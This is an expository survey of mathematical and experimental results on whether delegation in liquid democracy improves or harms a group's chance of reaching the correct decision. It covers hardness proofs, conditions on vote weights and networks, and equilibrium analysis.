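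Delegation here doubles the expected number of wrong votes in the star, from about one to about two. Under direct voting, errors usually come one or two at a time, and a single error is enough to lose, whereas delegation produces 101 errors at once, but only in the 2% of cases when the centre is wrong. The mean number of correct votes falls from 99.98 to 98.98. Both means are below half of 201, so the rise in the standard deviation from 1 to 14 helps the group.

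*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. Voters first delegate, and then a public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, changes how reliable each of them is. In this model, a beneficial delegation rule may send votes to people whose average competence is lower.

Better-informed delegates can make a group less accurate because delegation does not ensure that the votes they attract are in proportion to their advantage. *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) points to the classical result that a group of independent voters is most accurate when each voter's weight is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's competence. By this standard, a voter with competence 0.7 should have about twice the weight of one with 0.6. In the committee of seven, Karim (0.7) had four times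 the weight of Otto (0.6). If Karim, Marta and Otto had cast one vote each, they would have been right 72% of the time instead of 70%.

### Why the best delegations are hard to find

Suppose an organiser knew the whole network and everybody's competence, and could tell each member whether to vote or delegate. Caragiannis and Micha call finding the most accurate arrangement the "optimal delegation problem". If 100 voters have three choices each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to try.

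Calculating the accuracy of any one arrangement is quick. Becker and colleagues describe a method that takes the final voters one at a time and tracks the probability of each possible number of correct votes. It takes about n² steps for n voters, or about a million for 1,000 voters.

Finding the best arrangement of delegations is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists doubt this, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026. If P and NP differ, any method that always finds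 the best delegations must take impractically long on some large networks.

The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and m conditions. Each condition lists three statements about the variables, at least one of which must be true. Deciding whether the variables can be set to meet all m conditions is a standard NP-hard problem. The corresponding network has 200m² + 1 voters. One is always right, and the others have competence 1/2.

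In this network, votes can flow to two people. If each ends up with exactly 100m² votes, the group is right 75% of the time, because the infallible voter breaks the tie whenever the two disagree. Caragiannis and Micha show that every other arrangement is right at most 11/16 of the time, or 68.75%, and that the equal split is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could reliably tell these two accuracies apart would solve the puzzle, so even estimating the best possible accuracy to within 1/16 is NP-hard.

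The difficulty is in directing thousands of votes along the available links so that they divide evenly. Finding experts is not part of it, because almost everyone in this network is equally competent. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) proves that the problem is also NP-hard in a variant where a vote loses weight each time someone passes it on.

Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters acting independently should be expected to find what a coordinator cannot. The question has some force against the claim that free delegation leads to the best possible result. But the proof concerns the best arrangement on the worst networks, and a group can improve a great deal on direct voting without reaching the optimum. The difficulty also depends on restricting who may delegate to whom. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, describe a centralised method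 that achieves optimal accuracy when voters may split their votes and anyone may delegate to anyone. Becker and colleagues regard the difficulty as normal for network problems that involve probabilities.

### How far an efficient method can fall short

Becker and colleagues nevertheless proved a stronger result. Unless P = NP, for any constant C, however large, no efficient algorithm can guarantee delegations whose accuracy is at least (ln n)⁻ᶜ times the optimum, where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, this factor is about 7% when C = 1 and 0.5% when C = 2.

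Becker and colleagues' proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, such as the fewest shops that together stock everything you need. In the network, each item becomes a block of voters and each set becomes a single voter with competence 1/2. A block can delegate to the voter for any set that contains its item. The network also includes a crowd of unconnected voters with competence below 1/2. The numbers are chosen so that the group is almost certain to fail unless every block's votes are correct.

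If the blocks rely on s different set voters, all s must be right, which happens with probability (1/2)ˢ. The group is therefore most accurate when the blocks rely on as few set voters as the network allows, and finding the fewest is the set cover problem. Concentrating votes helps here, although it made the group less accurate in the star.

The hard cases are also special. If the smallest cover has five sets, the best delegations are right about 3% of the time, and the theorem rules out any guarantee of finding delegations that achieve a decent fraction of that 3%. It doesn't describe a group that could have been almost certainly right if the calculation had been easier.

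Becker and colleagues identify two conditions under which an efficient method always achieves at least half the optimum. The first is that nobody has competence below 1/2, in which case direct voting is enough. The second is that every voter can reach every other through a chain of links. Everyone can then delegate, directly or through others, to the most competent voter. If that voter's competence is at least 1/2, the group is right at least half the time. If it is below 1/2, giving that voter all the votes is optimal, because pooling judgements makes a group less accurate when every member is more often wrong than right.

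Half the optimum is a low standard, since the optimum is at most 100% and a coin toss is right 50% of the time. But the two conditions show that the extreme hardness arises only when voters are misinformed and the network is poorly connected.

### Simulations with misinformed voters

We can learn little about ordinary networks from worst cases, so Becker and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated random networks of 11 to 201 voters in three ways: one placed links at random, one produced a few very well-connected voters, and one produced "small worlds", in which most links are local but a few shortcuts join distant voters. They drew competences from a mixture of 10% experts (centred on 0.7), 70% average voters (centred on 0.5) and 20% misinformed voters (centred on 0.3). Each result was an average over 50 runs, with five sets of competences on each of ten networks.

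They compared direct voting with six delegation methods. In four, a central organiser looks for good final voters and assigns the others to them. The fifth is the capped method of Kahng and colleagues. The sixth, called "emerging", has no organiser. Each voter either votes personally or delegates to a better-informed neighbour, choosing at random among these people with probabilities proportional to their competence. The methods used competences known only to the nearest band of 0.1.

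All six delegation methods beat direct voting by a wide margin, including the one with no organiser. Their accuracy rose with network size and the number of links. It fell when voters could judge competence less precisely, but remained fairly high even when the bands were 0.3 wide. On networks of up to 13 voters, where the exact optimum could be computed, the best methods with an organiser came close to it. Finding good delegations seems much easier on these networks than the worst-case theorem might suggest.

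The choice of competences, however, makes direct voting fail. The mixture averages 0.48, and 201 independent voters with competence 0.48 reach a correct majority less than 30% of the time. Becker and colleagues give the same explanation for direct voting's poor results. Their simulations are good evidence that delegation can improve accuracy when average competence is slightly below 1/2. They don't test the disputed case, in which the average is slightly above 1/2 and direct voting works, so delegation could make the group less accurate.

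One comparison within the simulations bears on this view. Two of the organised methods build up the set of final voters one at a time and tend to stop early. They produced the most competent final voters of any method but weren't the most accurate, and Becker and colleagues attribute this to having too few final voters.

### The case for the defence

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, answer Caragiannis and Micha's critique point by point and conclude that it has little or no relevance to real voting.

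They start by assuming that misinformed people delegate to the even more misinformed. They think people choose delegates by trust and reputation, usually long before they know what the vote is about. They estimate that this describes 99% of delegations, extrapolating from data on the German Pirate Party that don't distinguish standing delegations from fresh ones. The figure is little more than a guess, but the point behind it is reasonable. A student who is bad at mathematics may well trust a professor of mathematics. This doesn't refute the first theorem, though, because the proof also works when every leaf delegates to somebody better.

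Butterworth and Booth reply to the second result that a harmful structure would be a small, unusual part of a large electorate. Their reply holds for large electorates when one option has a clear lead, but not when the vote is close. In the earlier electorate of a million, delegation by fewer than 1% of voters reduced accuracy by 20 points because the vote was so close. If the other voters had averaged 0.55 in competence, the correct option would have led by far too much for those few votes to matter.

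They add that such structures would tend to cancel out because each has an equally likely mirror image, but the losses add up when voters delegate only to better-informed people. In the mirror image of the star of 101, the 100 unconnected voters are always right, the leaves have competence 0.01 and the centre has competence 0.02. Direct voting is right 64% of the time, since a single correct vote from the star is enough. If the margin α is small enough for the leaves to delegate to the better-informed centre, accuracy falls to 2% when they all do so and to 41% when only half do. Voters who follow this rule therefore do badly in both structures, because they refuse a helpful delegation in the original star and make a harmful one in its mirror image.

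The defence relies mainly on Condorcet's jury theorem. Butterworth and Booth argue that a large electorate is practically guaranteed to be right if there is a limit on each delegate's weight and a minimum number of final voters. This assumes that average competence is above 1/2. The average in the example with 201 voters is 0.497, so they exclude that example by assumption and don't answer it. The same assumption excludes Becker's hard networks, which have many misinformed voters.

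The argument is much stronger where the assumption holds. In the first electorate of 10,001, the average competence is about 0.505, and limiting the centre to 20 votes would raise accuracy from 60% to more than 99%. The same limit would make the second electorate much less accurate, because it can succeed only if the centre casts all the leaves' votes. Butterworth and Booth guarantee nothing for the second electorate, since its average competence is below 1/2, but the members of a real group may not know which kind of electorate they are in.

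"Enough" final voters can also mean a large number. With equal weights and an average competence of 0.55, a group needs more than 500 of them to be right 99% of the time, and with an average of 0.52 it needs about 3,400. A national electorate could easily meet this condition, but most clubs and committees couldn't. The final voters must also judge independently, which a limit on weight doesn't ensure.

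Finding the best delegations is NP-hard, but Butterworth and Booth reply that a group that is almost certain to be right anyway doesn't need the best ones. This is correct, so NP-hardness alone doesn't count against liquid democracy. However, their reply assumes a large number of independent voters whose average competence is clearly above 1/2, and direct voting would also be almost certain to be right under that condition. Delegation could then add almost nothing to accuracy. Butterworth and Booth can accept this, because they hope to replace representative democracy and value delegation chiefly for letting people take part who have no time to study every question.

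## The view that delegation is safe when votes are spread widely

Butterworth and Booth's defence assumed that no delegate would hold too many votes. Two other teams have worked out when that assumption holds without an enforced limit. Halpern and colleagues study typical electorates instead of the worst ones, and leave out the network. Chatterjee and colleagues look for kinds of network on which delegation is safe. Both teams prove that delegation does no harm in large electorates as long as the votes are spread among enough people. But "large" sometimes means far larger than any real electorate, and several of the proofs depend on conditions that a short summary leaves out.

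### What has to hold for delegation to do no harm

In Halpern's model, each voter's competence is drawn independently from the same distribution, and anyone may delegate to anyone. A voter of competence x delegates with probability q(x), and a voter who delegates chooses any given person of competence y with probability proportional to φ(x, y). Voters don't have to know anyone's competence. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same work, describes q and φ as a way of capturing tacit knowledge.

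Because competences and delegations are now both random, almost any rule will do badly for some electorates. The do-no-harm requirement therefore becomes probabilistic. For any tolerance, the probability of a loss larger than that tolerance must tend to zero as the electorate grows.

Halpern and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough, provided that each holds with a probability tending to 1:

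- **Weight condition:** the largest weight, W, grows more slowly than the number of voters, n, so that W/n tends to zero.
- **Improvement condition:** delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount, r.

The proof starts from the variance of the number of correct votes, which with delegation is Σw²p(1 − p). For any competence, p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. Each w² is at most W × w, and the weights add up to at most n. Therefore

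variance ≤ ¼ Σw² ≤ ¼ W Σw ≤ nW/4.

Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most variance ÷ t². With t = rn/2, this gives

Pr(correct votes fall short of their mean by rn/2 or more) ≤ (nW/4) ÷ (rn/2)² = W/(r²n).

The weight condition makes this tend to zero. Similarly, under direct voting, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the number of correct votes exceeds its mean by rn/2 or more with probability at most exp(−r²n/2).

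Delegation raises the mean by at least rn, so the point rn/2 above the mean for direct voting is at least rn/2 below the mean for delegation. If this point is at or below n/2, direct voting almost certainly fails. If it is above n/2, delegation almost certainly succeeds. In both cases, delegation reduces accuracy at most negligibly.

In an electorate of a million where delegation raises average competence by 0.1, the bound W/(r²n) is 1% if nobody holds more than 100 votes. If somebody holds 10,000 votes, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. On the original star, the centre holds all n votes, so W/n stays at 1 and the bound doesn't improve as the electorate grows.

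The normal approximation described earlier required weights to grow more slowly than √n. Here they may grow almost as fast as n, because the improvement condition gives a margin proportional to n. Without that margin, even small weights can make delegation less accurate in a close contest. Suppose a million voters all have competence 0.502. Direct voting is right about 99.997% of the time, since the expected majority is four standard deviations above half. If 10,000 of them cast 100 votes each, the standard deviation rises from 500 to 5,000 and accuracy falls to about 66%, although nobody controls more than 0.01% of the votes. If those 10,000 people instead have competence 0.522, accuracy rises above 99.999%.

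The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *STOC Reviews*, an undated reply to conference referees by Halpern's team, gives the example of one voter who holds a quarter of all votes. If everybody else votes personally, with an average competence above 2/3, their correct votes make up more than 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the total, so the group is right even when that voter is wrong. But if one voter of competence 3/4 holds a third of the votes and the rest have competence 3/5, the others' correct votes make up only 40% of the total. The group is then wrong whenever that one voter is, so in a large electorate delegation lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, even though it raises average competence from 0.60 to 0.65.

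### When the gain approaches 1

Halpern and colleagues add a crossing condition for positive gain. For at least one distribution of competences, the average competence must be below 1/2 under direct voting and above 1/2 with delegation, each by a fixed amount. These inequalities imply that direct voting is almost always wrong and delegation almost always right, so the gain tends to 1, which is much more than the original positive-gain condition requires.

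Such large gains are possible only in populations where direct voting would give the wrong result. If average competence is above 1/2, the theorem rules out harm to a large electorate but can't guarantee any noticeable benefit.

### Three ways of choosing a delegate

Halpern and colleagues then show that three models of delegation satisfy all three conditions. The results hold for every continuous distribution of competences, under which no two voters have exactly the same competence.

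| Model | Who delegates | To whom | Largest weight in a large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone, with the same probability p | Any more competent person, all equally likely | At most n^δ, for some δ below 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less competent voters more often | Anyone, all equally likely | At most a multiple of log n |
| General continuous | Everyone, with the same probability p | Anyone, with more competent people more likely | At most a multiple of log n |

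#### Upward delegation

Under upward delegation, weights build up as if voters arrived one at a time, from most to least competent. The first has nobody to delegate to and must vote. Each later voter delegates with probability p to a random earlier voter, and otherwise votes directly. A delegated vote goes to whoever casts that earlier voter's vote, so someone who holds s of the first t votes receives the next one with probability p × s/t.

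This is a Pólya urn process, in which balls arrive one by one and tend to join the fullest bins. Here each ball also has a probability 1 − p of starting a new bin. Berinsky and colleagues prove that if p is below 1, no single voter ends up with a fixed share of the votes, even though fuller bins attract more balls. With a probability tending to 1, the largest weight stays below n^δ, where δ can be any number between 3/4 + p/4 and 1. They found no earlier bound of this kind in the large literature on urns.

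The proof treats bins that start early separately from those that start late. For early bins it uses the expected size. A bin that starts with the k-th ball has expected size Γ(n + p)Γ(k) ÷ (Γ(k + p)Γ(n)) after n balls, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the most competent voter, who starts the first bin, this is roughly n^p ÷ Γ(1 + p). In an electorate of a million it gives these figures:

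| Probability of delegating, p | Expected weight of the most competent voter | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 34,000 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 261,000 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 875,000 | 87% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Upward delegation therefore needs a fixed share of people who never delegate, whatever their competence. If everyone who can delegate does so, all votes end up with the most competent voter. With competences between 0.55 and 0.8, a large group would then be right about 80% of the time, while direct voting would almost always be right.

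Even when p is below 1, protection can grow slowly with the size of the electorate. At p = 0.9, the most competent voter's expected share of the votes falls in proportion to n^(−0.1), so the electorate must be about a thousand times larger to halve it. The published bound guarantees even less protection. At p = 0.5, it allows a largest weight of nearly 180,000 in an electorate of a million, although the most competent voter's expected weight is only 1,100.

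The improvement condition is easier to meet. If competences range evenly from 0 to 1, upward delegation raises the average competence behind the votes from 1/2 to 1/(2 − p), which is 2/3 when half the voters delegate. If they range evenly from 0 to 0.8, the same rate of delegation raises the average from 0.4 to 0.53. The second case also meets the crossing condition, since a large group would almost always be wrong without delegation and almost always right with it.

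#### Confidence-based delegation

Under confidence-based delegation, voters know something about their own competence but nothing about anybody else's. The less competent they are, the more likely they are to delegate, and they pick the delegate at random.

Picking a delegate at random can help because the person picked may delegate in turn. A vote keeps moving until it reaches somebody who chooses to vote, and such people tend to be more competent than average. If competences range evenly from 0 to 1 and a voter of competence x delegates with probability 1 − x, half the voters delegate. The average competence of the other half is the average of x² divided by the average of x, or (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

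The weights stay small because everyone is equally likely to be chosen as a delegate. The people who delegate to a final voter, those who delegate to them, and so on form what mathematicians call a branching process. If p is the overall share of voters who delegate, each person receives p direct delegations on average, so a final voter's expected weight is about 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), which is only 2 when p = 1/2. The probability of a large weight falls exponentially as the weight increases, so the largest weight among n voters grows only in proportion to log n. In an electorate of a million, it would be around 45 votes if half the people delegate and around a thousand if nine in ten do.

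Votes caught in cycles count as wrong, but Halpern and colleagues show that with high probability at most (log n)² voters are in cycles. Even counting everyone who delegates to them, these voters make up a share of the electorate that approaches zero as the electorate grows.

The result depends on people judging their own competence correctly, at least on average. If the least competent are the most overconfident, so that they vote themselves while the better informed delegate, delegation lowers the average competence behind the votes. For example, if competences range evenly from 0 to 1 and a voter of competence x delegates with probability x, that average falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The improvement condition then fails, even though the weights are just as small.

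#### General continuous delegation

In the general continuous model, every voter delegates with the same probability p, and more competent voters are somewhat more likely to be chosen as delegates. Voters may also delegate to somebody less competent than themselves. The function φ must be positive and continuous, and it must increase with the delegate's competence.

Some voters now attract more delegations than others, so Halpern and colleagues sort them into a fixed number of narrow competence bands and use a branching process with one type of voter for each band. They tabulate how many direct delegations a voter in each band can expect from every other band. They show that each step back along the chains still multiplies the expected number of votes by roughly p. Since p is below 1, the chains die out and the largest weight again grows only in proportion to log n.

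It is harder to show that average competence rises. On average, each delegating voter chooses somebody of above-average competence, but a popular delegate might pass many votes to somebody very incompetent and undo much of the gain. The limit on weights prevents any one delegate from passing on enough votes to do this.

The rise in average competence may be small. Suppose that competences range evenly from 0 to 1, half the voters delegate, and the most competent person is twice as likely as the least competent to be chosen as a delegate. Average competence, weighted by votes, then rises from 0.5 to about 0.53, which still prevents harm in a large enough electorate.

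### How evenly people must spread their delegations

A referee quoted in *STOC Reviews* objected that the result depends largely on drawing competences at random. If one person were infallible and everybody else had competence below 0.6, the referee argued, a constant fraction of voters would delegate to that person. But draws from a fixed distribution almost never produce such a lone expert, because the number of comparable people grows with the electorate.

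Defenders of this view reply that a lone expert would still attract few votes. If the chance of being chosen is proportional to competence, and the other voters' competence averages 0.5, each person who delegates in an electorate of a million has about a two-in-a-million chance of choosing an infallible voter. If half the electorate delegates, the expert can expect about one direct delegation.

This answers the objection as stated, but it also shows that the model's preference for expertise is mild. An infallible person is only twice as likely to be chosen as the average voter. For 1% of a million voters to delegate directly to a well-known expert, that expert would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to be chosen as someone who receives one delegation. The theorem allows a ratio that large if it stays fixed as the electorate grows, but the limit on weights would then apply only in electorates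 much larger than a million.

Another referee doubted that random delegation is realistic for a whole society, since people learn about one another through networks such as Twitter, where a few accounts have enormous followings. Halpern's team agreed that studying such networks was a natural next step, and said that their model was better suited to fairly large, well-connected organisations. They also noted that the results extend to networks in which each voter's neighbours are chosen uniformly at random from the electorate, but the networks the referee described do not meet that condition.

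### Two lemmas for voters on a network

Chatterjee and colleagues return to the original setting, with fixed competences and delegation only to approved neighbours. Their results rest on two lemmas, one for electorates where few people delegate and one for electorates where nobody gets many votes.

The few-delegations lemma, mentioned earlier, applies when fewer than n^(1/2−ε) of the n voters delegate and all competences lie between β and 1 − β, for some fixed β above zero. Delegation can then change the outcome only if the direct vote would have been within n^(1/2−ε) votes of a tie. Under direct voting, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at least √(nβ(1 − β)), which grows faster than n^(1/2−ε), so the chance of a result that close tends to zero as n grows.

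It does so slowly when ε is small. With a million voters and competences between 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at least 400. If n^0.25, or about 32, people delegate, they change the result at most about 3% of the time. If n^0.4, or about 250, people delegate, they change it at most about 25% of the time. Both numbers of delegators satisfy the lemma's condition.

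The small-weight lemma applies to any network. If no final voter has weight above w, the number of correct votes stays within √(n^(1+ε) × w) of its mean, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n^ε. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the final voters and uses the same bound on the squared weights as Halpern's proof. For a million voters with ε = 0.1, if the largest weight is 100, the number of correct votes is within about 20,000 of its mean more than 99.9% of the time. If the largest weight is 10,000, the range is about 200,000 votes.

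Delegation can do harm even when every weight is small, as the example of a million voters with competence 0.502 showed. But each delegation to an approved neighbour adds at least α to the expected number of correct votes. If enough people delegate, the total increase exceeds the random variation, and delegation is safe. If very few delegate, the few-delegations lemma applies.

Chatterjee and colleagues summarise both lemmas as ways of preserving enough variance in the outcome. This wording can mislead, because concentrating votes increases the variance of the number of correct votes. The few-delegations lemma does rely on direct voting having a large variance, which makes the effect of a few delegated votes small by comparison. But the small-weight lemma works because having many final voters keeps the variance low.

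### Which networks are safe, and under which rules

Chatterjee and colleagues use these lemmas and a separate argument that covers randomly chosen delegates to prove that delegation does no harm on four kinds of network. A voter's degree is their number of neighbours.

| Network | Who delegates | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: everybody knows everybody | Voters with at least j(n) approved neighbours | The proof needs j(n) to grow with n but stay at or below n/3 |
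| Random regular: everybody has d random neighbours | Voters with at least j(d) approved neighbours, where j(d) is a fraction of d | The links are random and unrelated to competence |
| Limited largest degree | Any voters with an approved neighbour | Degrees of at most n^(α/(2+ε)); competences between β and 1 − β |
| Limited smallest degree | Voters who approve at least two-thirds of their neighbours | Degrees of at least n^ε; competences between β and 1 − β |

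They also prove strong positive gain, their term for a gain on every instance in a class instead of just one at each large size. For example, if α is 0.1 and more than half of the voters delegate, the average competence behind the votes rises by more than 0.05, which lifts any average between 0.45 and 0.5 above 1/2. As in Halpern's model, the gains are proved for groups whose average competence is below 1/2.

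#### Complete networks

On a complete network, a voter with at least j(n) approved neighbours delegates to one of them at random, and everybody else votes. The j(n) most competent voters can never delegate, because each has fewer than j(n) voters above them. Everybody who delegates effectively copies the vote of a random, more competent person.

Delegation makes votes depend on one another, but only to a limited extent. Each delegation passes a vote to someone whose competence is at least α higher, so with α = 0.1 a vote can move at most ten times. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the voters into bands of width α, so that no voter approves another in the same band, and add up the possible shortfall across the bands. The total shortfall is at most of order n ÷ (α × j(n)^(1/3)). As a share of n, it shrinks to zero only if the threshold j(n) grows without limit.

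Their theorem includes no such minimum for the threshold, but it fails without one. In a complete network with one voter of competence 4/5, everyone else at 2/3, and α = 0.1, every vote goes to the same person if one approved neighbour is enough for a voter to delegate. The group is then right 80% of the time, as on the original star, while direct voting is almost always right when the group is large. The extra links between the other voters make no difference, because those voters don't approve one another.

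With a threshold of two, nobody in this electorate delegates, but the same problem returns once there are two experts. Raising the threshold makes the problem smaller. In a large group with exactly as many experts of competence 4/5 as the threshold requires, the losses are the same as on the plain star with several centres, and they fall to 0.1 points with twenty-one experts. But any fixed threshold leaves some lasting loss, so protecting a complete network requires a threshold that rises with the size of the group.

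The upper limit of n/3 applies to electorates in which at least nine voters in ten are almost always right or almost always wrong. The few-delegations lemma doesn't cover these electorates because their votes vary too little. If fewer than n/3 voters are almost always right and at most a tenth are in between, the rest are almost always wrong, and the expected number of correct votes is below half. Direct voting then almost certainly gives the wrong result, so delegation can hardly make the result less accurate.

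#### Random regular networks

On a random regular network, each voter has d neighbours, chosen at random after everybody's competence is fixed. A voter who must approve 5 of 20 random neighbours behaves much like a voter on a complete network who must approve a quarter of the whole electorate. The proof makes this comparison precise and applies the argument for complete networks.

That the links are random matters as much as the equal number of neighbours. Because links have nothing to do with competence, an expert has no more of them than anybody else and can't become the centre of a star. In a real organisation, people may seek out the colleagues who know most, and the theorem doesn't cover networks formed this way.

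#### Networks where nobody knows too many people

Of the four theorems, only the one on limited largest degree holds for every rule under which votes go to approved neighbours. Its proof uses the fact that a vote can move at most about 1/α times. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, at most Δ people can delegate to a given voter directly, at most Δ² through one intermediary, and so on, so no voter's weight can be much above Δ^(1/α). If Δ is at most n^(α/(2+ε)), then Δ^(1/α) is at most n^(1/(2+ε)), which is below √n.

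This is a very strict limit. Ignoring ε, which makes it stricter still, it works out as follows:

| Margin α | Neighbours allowed in an electorate of a million | Electorate needed if someone has 150 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.2 | about 4 | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| 0.3 | about 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | about 30 | about 500 million |

At α = 0.1, the exact limit for an electorate of a million is just under 2, so nobody may know more than one other person. The limit is higher at α = 0.5, but then only people with a competence of 0.5 or less can approve anyone, so anyone who does better than a coin toss must vote directly.

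These figures don't imply that delegation is harmful on denser networks, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which everybody around a voter delegates towards that voter along the longest possible chains. In practice, most neighbours are not that much less competent, and many would delegate to somebody else. The limit is so low mainly because chains can be long. If delegates could not pass votes on, a voter with Δ neighbours could hold at most Δ + 1 votes. In an electorate of a million, voters could then have nearly 1,000 neighbours each under the same limit on weights.

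#### Networks where everybody knows enough people

The last theorem requires every voter to have at least n^ε neighbours and to delegate only if they approve at least two-thirds of them. The number of approved neighbours a delegating voter can choose from therefore grows with the electorate. Even if thousands of voters all approve the same people, their votes are spread over a growing number of delegates.

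Once again, the number may grow too slowly to help a real electorate. With a million voters and ε = 1/4, a voter needs about 32 neighbours and must approve 22 of them. Suppose α is 0.1 and there are 22 experts of competence 0.62. Everybody else has competence 0.51 and knows all the experts and ten other people. They all meet the threshold and delegate, so each expert holds about 45,000 votes. The group is right about 87% of the time, while direct voting is practically always right. This 13-point loss doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that such losses shrink to zero as electorates that satisfy the same conditions get larger.

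#### A summary that goes too far

In their conclusion, Chatterjee and colleagues write that on these classes of network "any local delegation mechanism will not cause harm". Their theorems support this only for networks whose largest degree is limited, and only if competences stay away from 0 and 1. The other three results cover particular rules, each of which requires voters to have enough approved neighbours. The local rule "delegate to a random approved neighbour, if you have one" loses 20 points on the complete network with a single expert.

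### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Kahng and colleagues build a network in which a given rule fails. It has a fixed number of centres, a growing number of leaves who all approve the centres, and many unconnected voters who keep the vote close. Each positive result excludes something this construction requires.

In Halpern's model, nobody can choose the network or the competences to suit the rule, and the number of good delegates grows with the electorate. A complete network has no unconnected voters, and a rising threshold would require more centres. On a random regular network, every voter has the same small number of neighbours, so nobody can serve as a centre. A limit on the largest degree also prevents centres from being connected to enough leaves. A minimum degree excludes unconnected voters and, combined with the two-thirds rule, forces the number of centres to grow.

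Neither the theorem nor the two defences show what happens on networks that are outside the safe classes but weren't designed to do harm, and many social networks may be like this. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that delegation works best where people don't differ too much in how many others they know. They suggest checking whether their conditions hold on Barabási–Albert networks, a standard model of social networks in which newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links. The best-connected person's degree in such a network grows roughly as √n, so it would be 1,000 or more in an electorate of a million. This is above the limit on the largest degree for every α below 1. The least-connected people have only a few links however large the network becomes, so the theorem on minimum degree doesn't apply either. Nor does Halpern's extension, which requires neighbours to be chosen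 uniformly at random. Neither defence yet offers a guarantee for networks with a few very well-connected people, which were the referee's concern.

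## The view that delegation helps only when it is rare, and what experiments found

The theorems so far take the way people delegate as given and calculate its effect on accuracy. But voters who want the group to be right could decide for themselves when delegating helps. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, prove that a finite group with some better-informed members can always become more accurate through some amount of delegation. In their main examples that amount is small. People delegated often in their two experiments, and accuracy did not improve.

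### Why some delegation can always help

In their model, a group has one or more experts, whom everybody can identify, and at least two non-experts. All experts have the same competence, p. Each non-expert's competence is drawn at random from a continuous distribution between 1/2 and p, and each knows only their own. A non-expert either votes or delegates, and a delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

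All voters want the correct option to win, so a set of strategies is an equilibrium if no single voter could make a correct decision more likely by changing their own strategy. Mooers and colleagues study equilibria in which all non-experts use the same strategy. In these equilibria, experts always vote, and non-experts delegate only if their competence is below some threshold.

The theorem states that every finite group of this kind has at least one equilibrium with some delegation that is more accurate than direct voting. To prove this, take the threshold that gives the group its highest possible accuracy. Because the voters share a goal, a 1998 result by Andrew McLennan implies that this threshold is an equilibrium. Direct voting is equivalent to a threshold of 1/2, at which nobody delegates. It is not an equilibrium, because a voter who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss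 would do better to delegate. The best threshold must therefore be above 1/2 and more accurate than direct voting.

The last step needs some chance of voters who are close to a coin toss. Suppose instead that every non-expert has competence of at least q, and that an odd-sized group has a single expert. Mooers and colleagues show that delegation then brings no improvement if

2 ln(q/(1 − q)) > ln(p/(1 − p)).

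In the original star, where the leaves have competence 2/3 and the centre has competence 4/5, the two sides are equal. So in an odd-sized star of at least five voters, the first delegation does not change accuracy, and a second lowers it.

The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Kahng and colleagues, because the best threshold depends on the size of the whole group, the number of experts and the distribution of competences, none of which a voter following a local rule knows.

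### A group of five

Suppose a group has one expert with competence 0.7 and four other members whose competences are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Direct voting is right 71.7% of the time. In the best equilibrium, non-experts delegate if their competence is below 0.543. Each therefore has about a 21.5% chance of delegating, and accuracy rises to 73.1%.

| Non-experts who delegate | How often this happens | Expert's weight | Accuracy of direct voting | Accuracy with delegation |
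|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| One | 42% | 2 | 71.3% | 73.4% |
| Two or more | 20% | 3 to 5 | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Average | | | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Direct voting does worse in the lower rows because those groups contain more people who are close to a coin toss.

A member with competence 0.6 should vote rather than delegate in this equilibrium, even though the expert is right 70% of the time. The member's choice matters only when the other votes are tied. If nobody else has delegated, a tie means that two of the three other non-experts voted against the expert. This is some evidence that the expert is wrong, and the expert is right in only 59% of such ties. If one other member has delegated, the expert holds two votes, and a tie means that both remaining members voted against the expert, who is then right just 46% of the time. If two others have delegated, the expert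 already has a majority and the member's choice makes no difference.

The average of the first two cases, weighted by how often each arises, is 54.3%, which equals the threshold. A voter whose competence is above this is more likely to be right than the expert in the situations where it matters who casts the vote.

The threshold also depends on how often the other members delegate. If none of them did, the expert would be right in 61% of the splits that matter, and a member with competence 0.6 should delegate. Each member has less reason to delegate as the others delegate more.

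If the non-experts all use some other threshold, accuracy changes as follows:

| Threshold | Share of non-experts who delegate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 71.7% |
| 0.543 | 21.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 71.8% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 70.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 70.0% |

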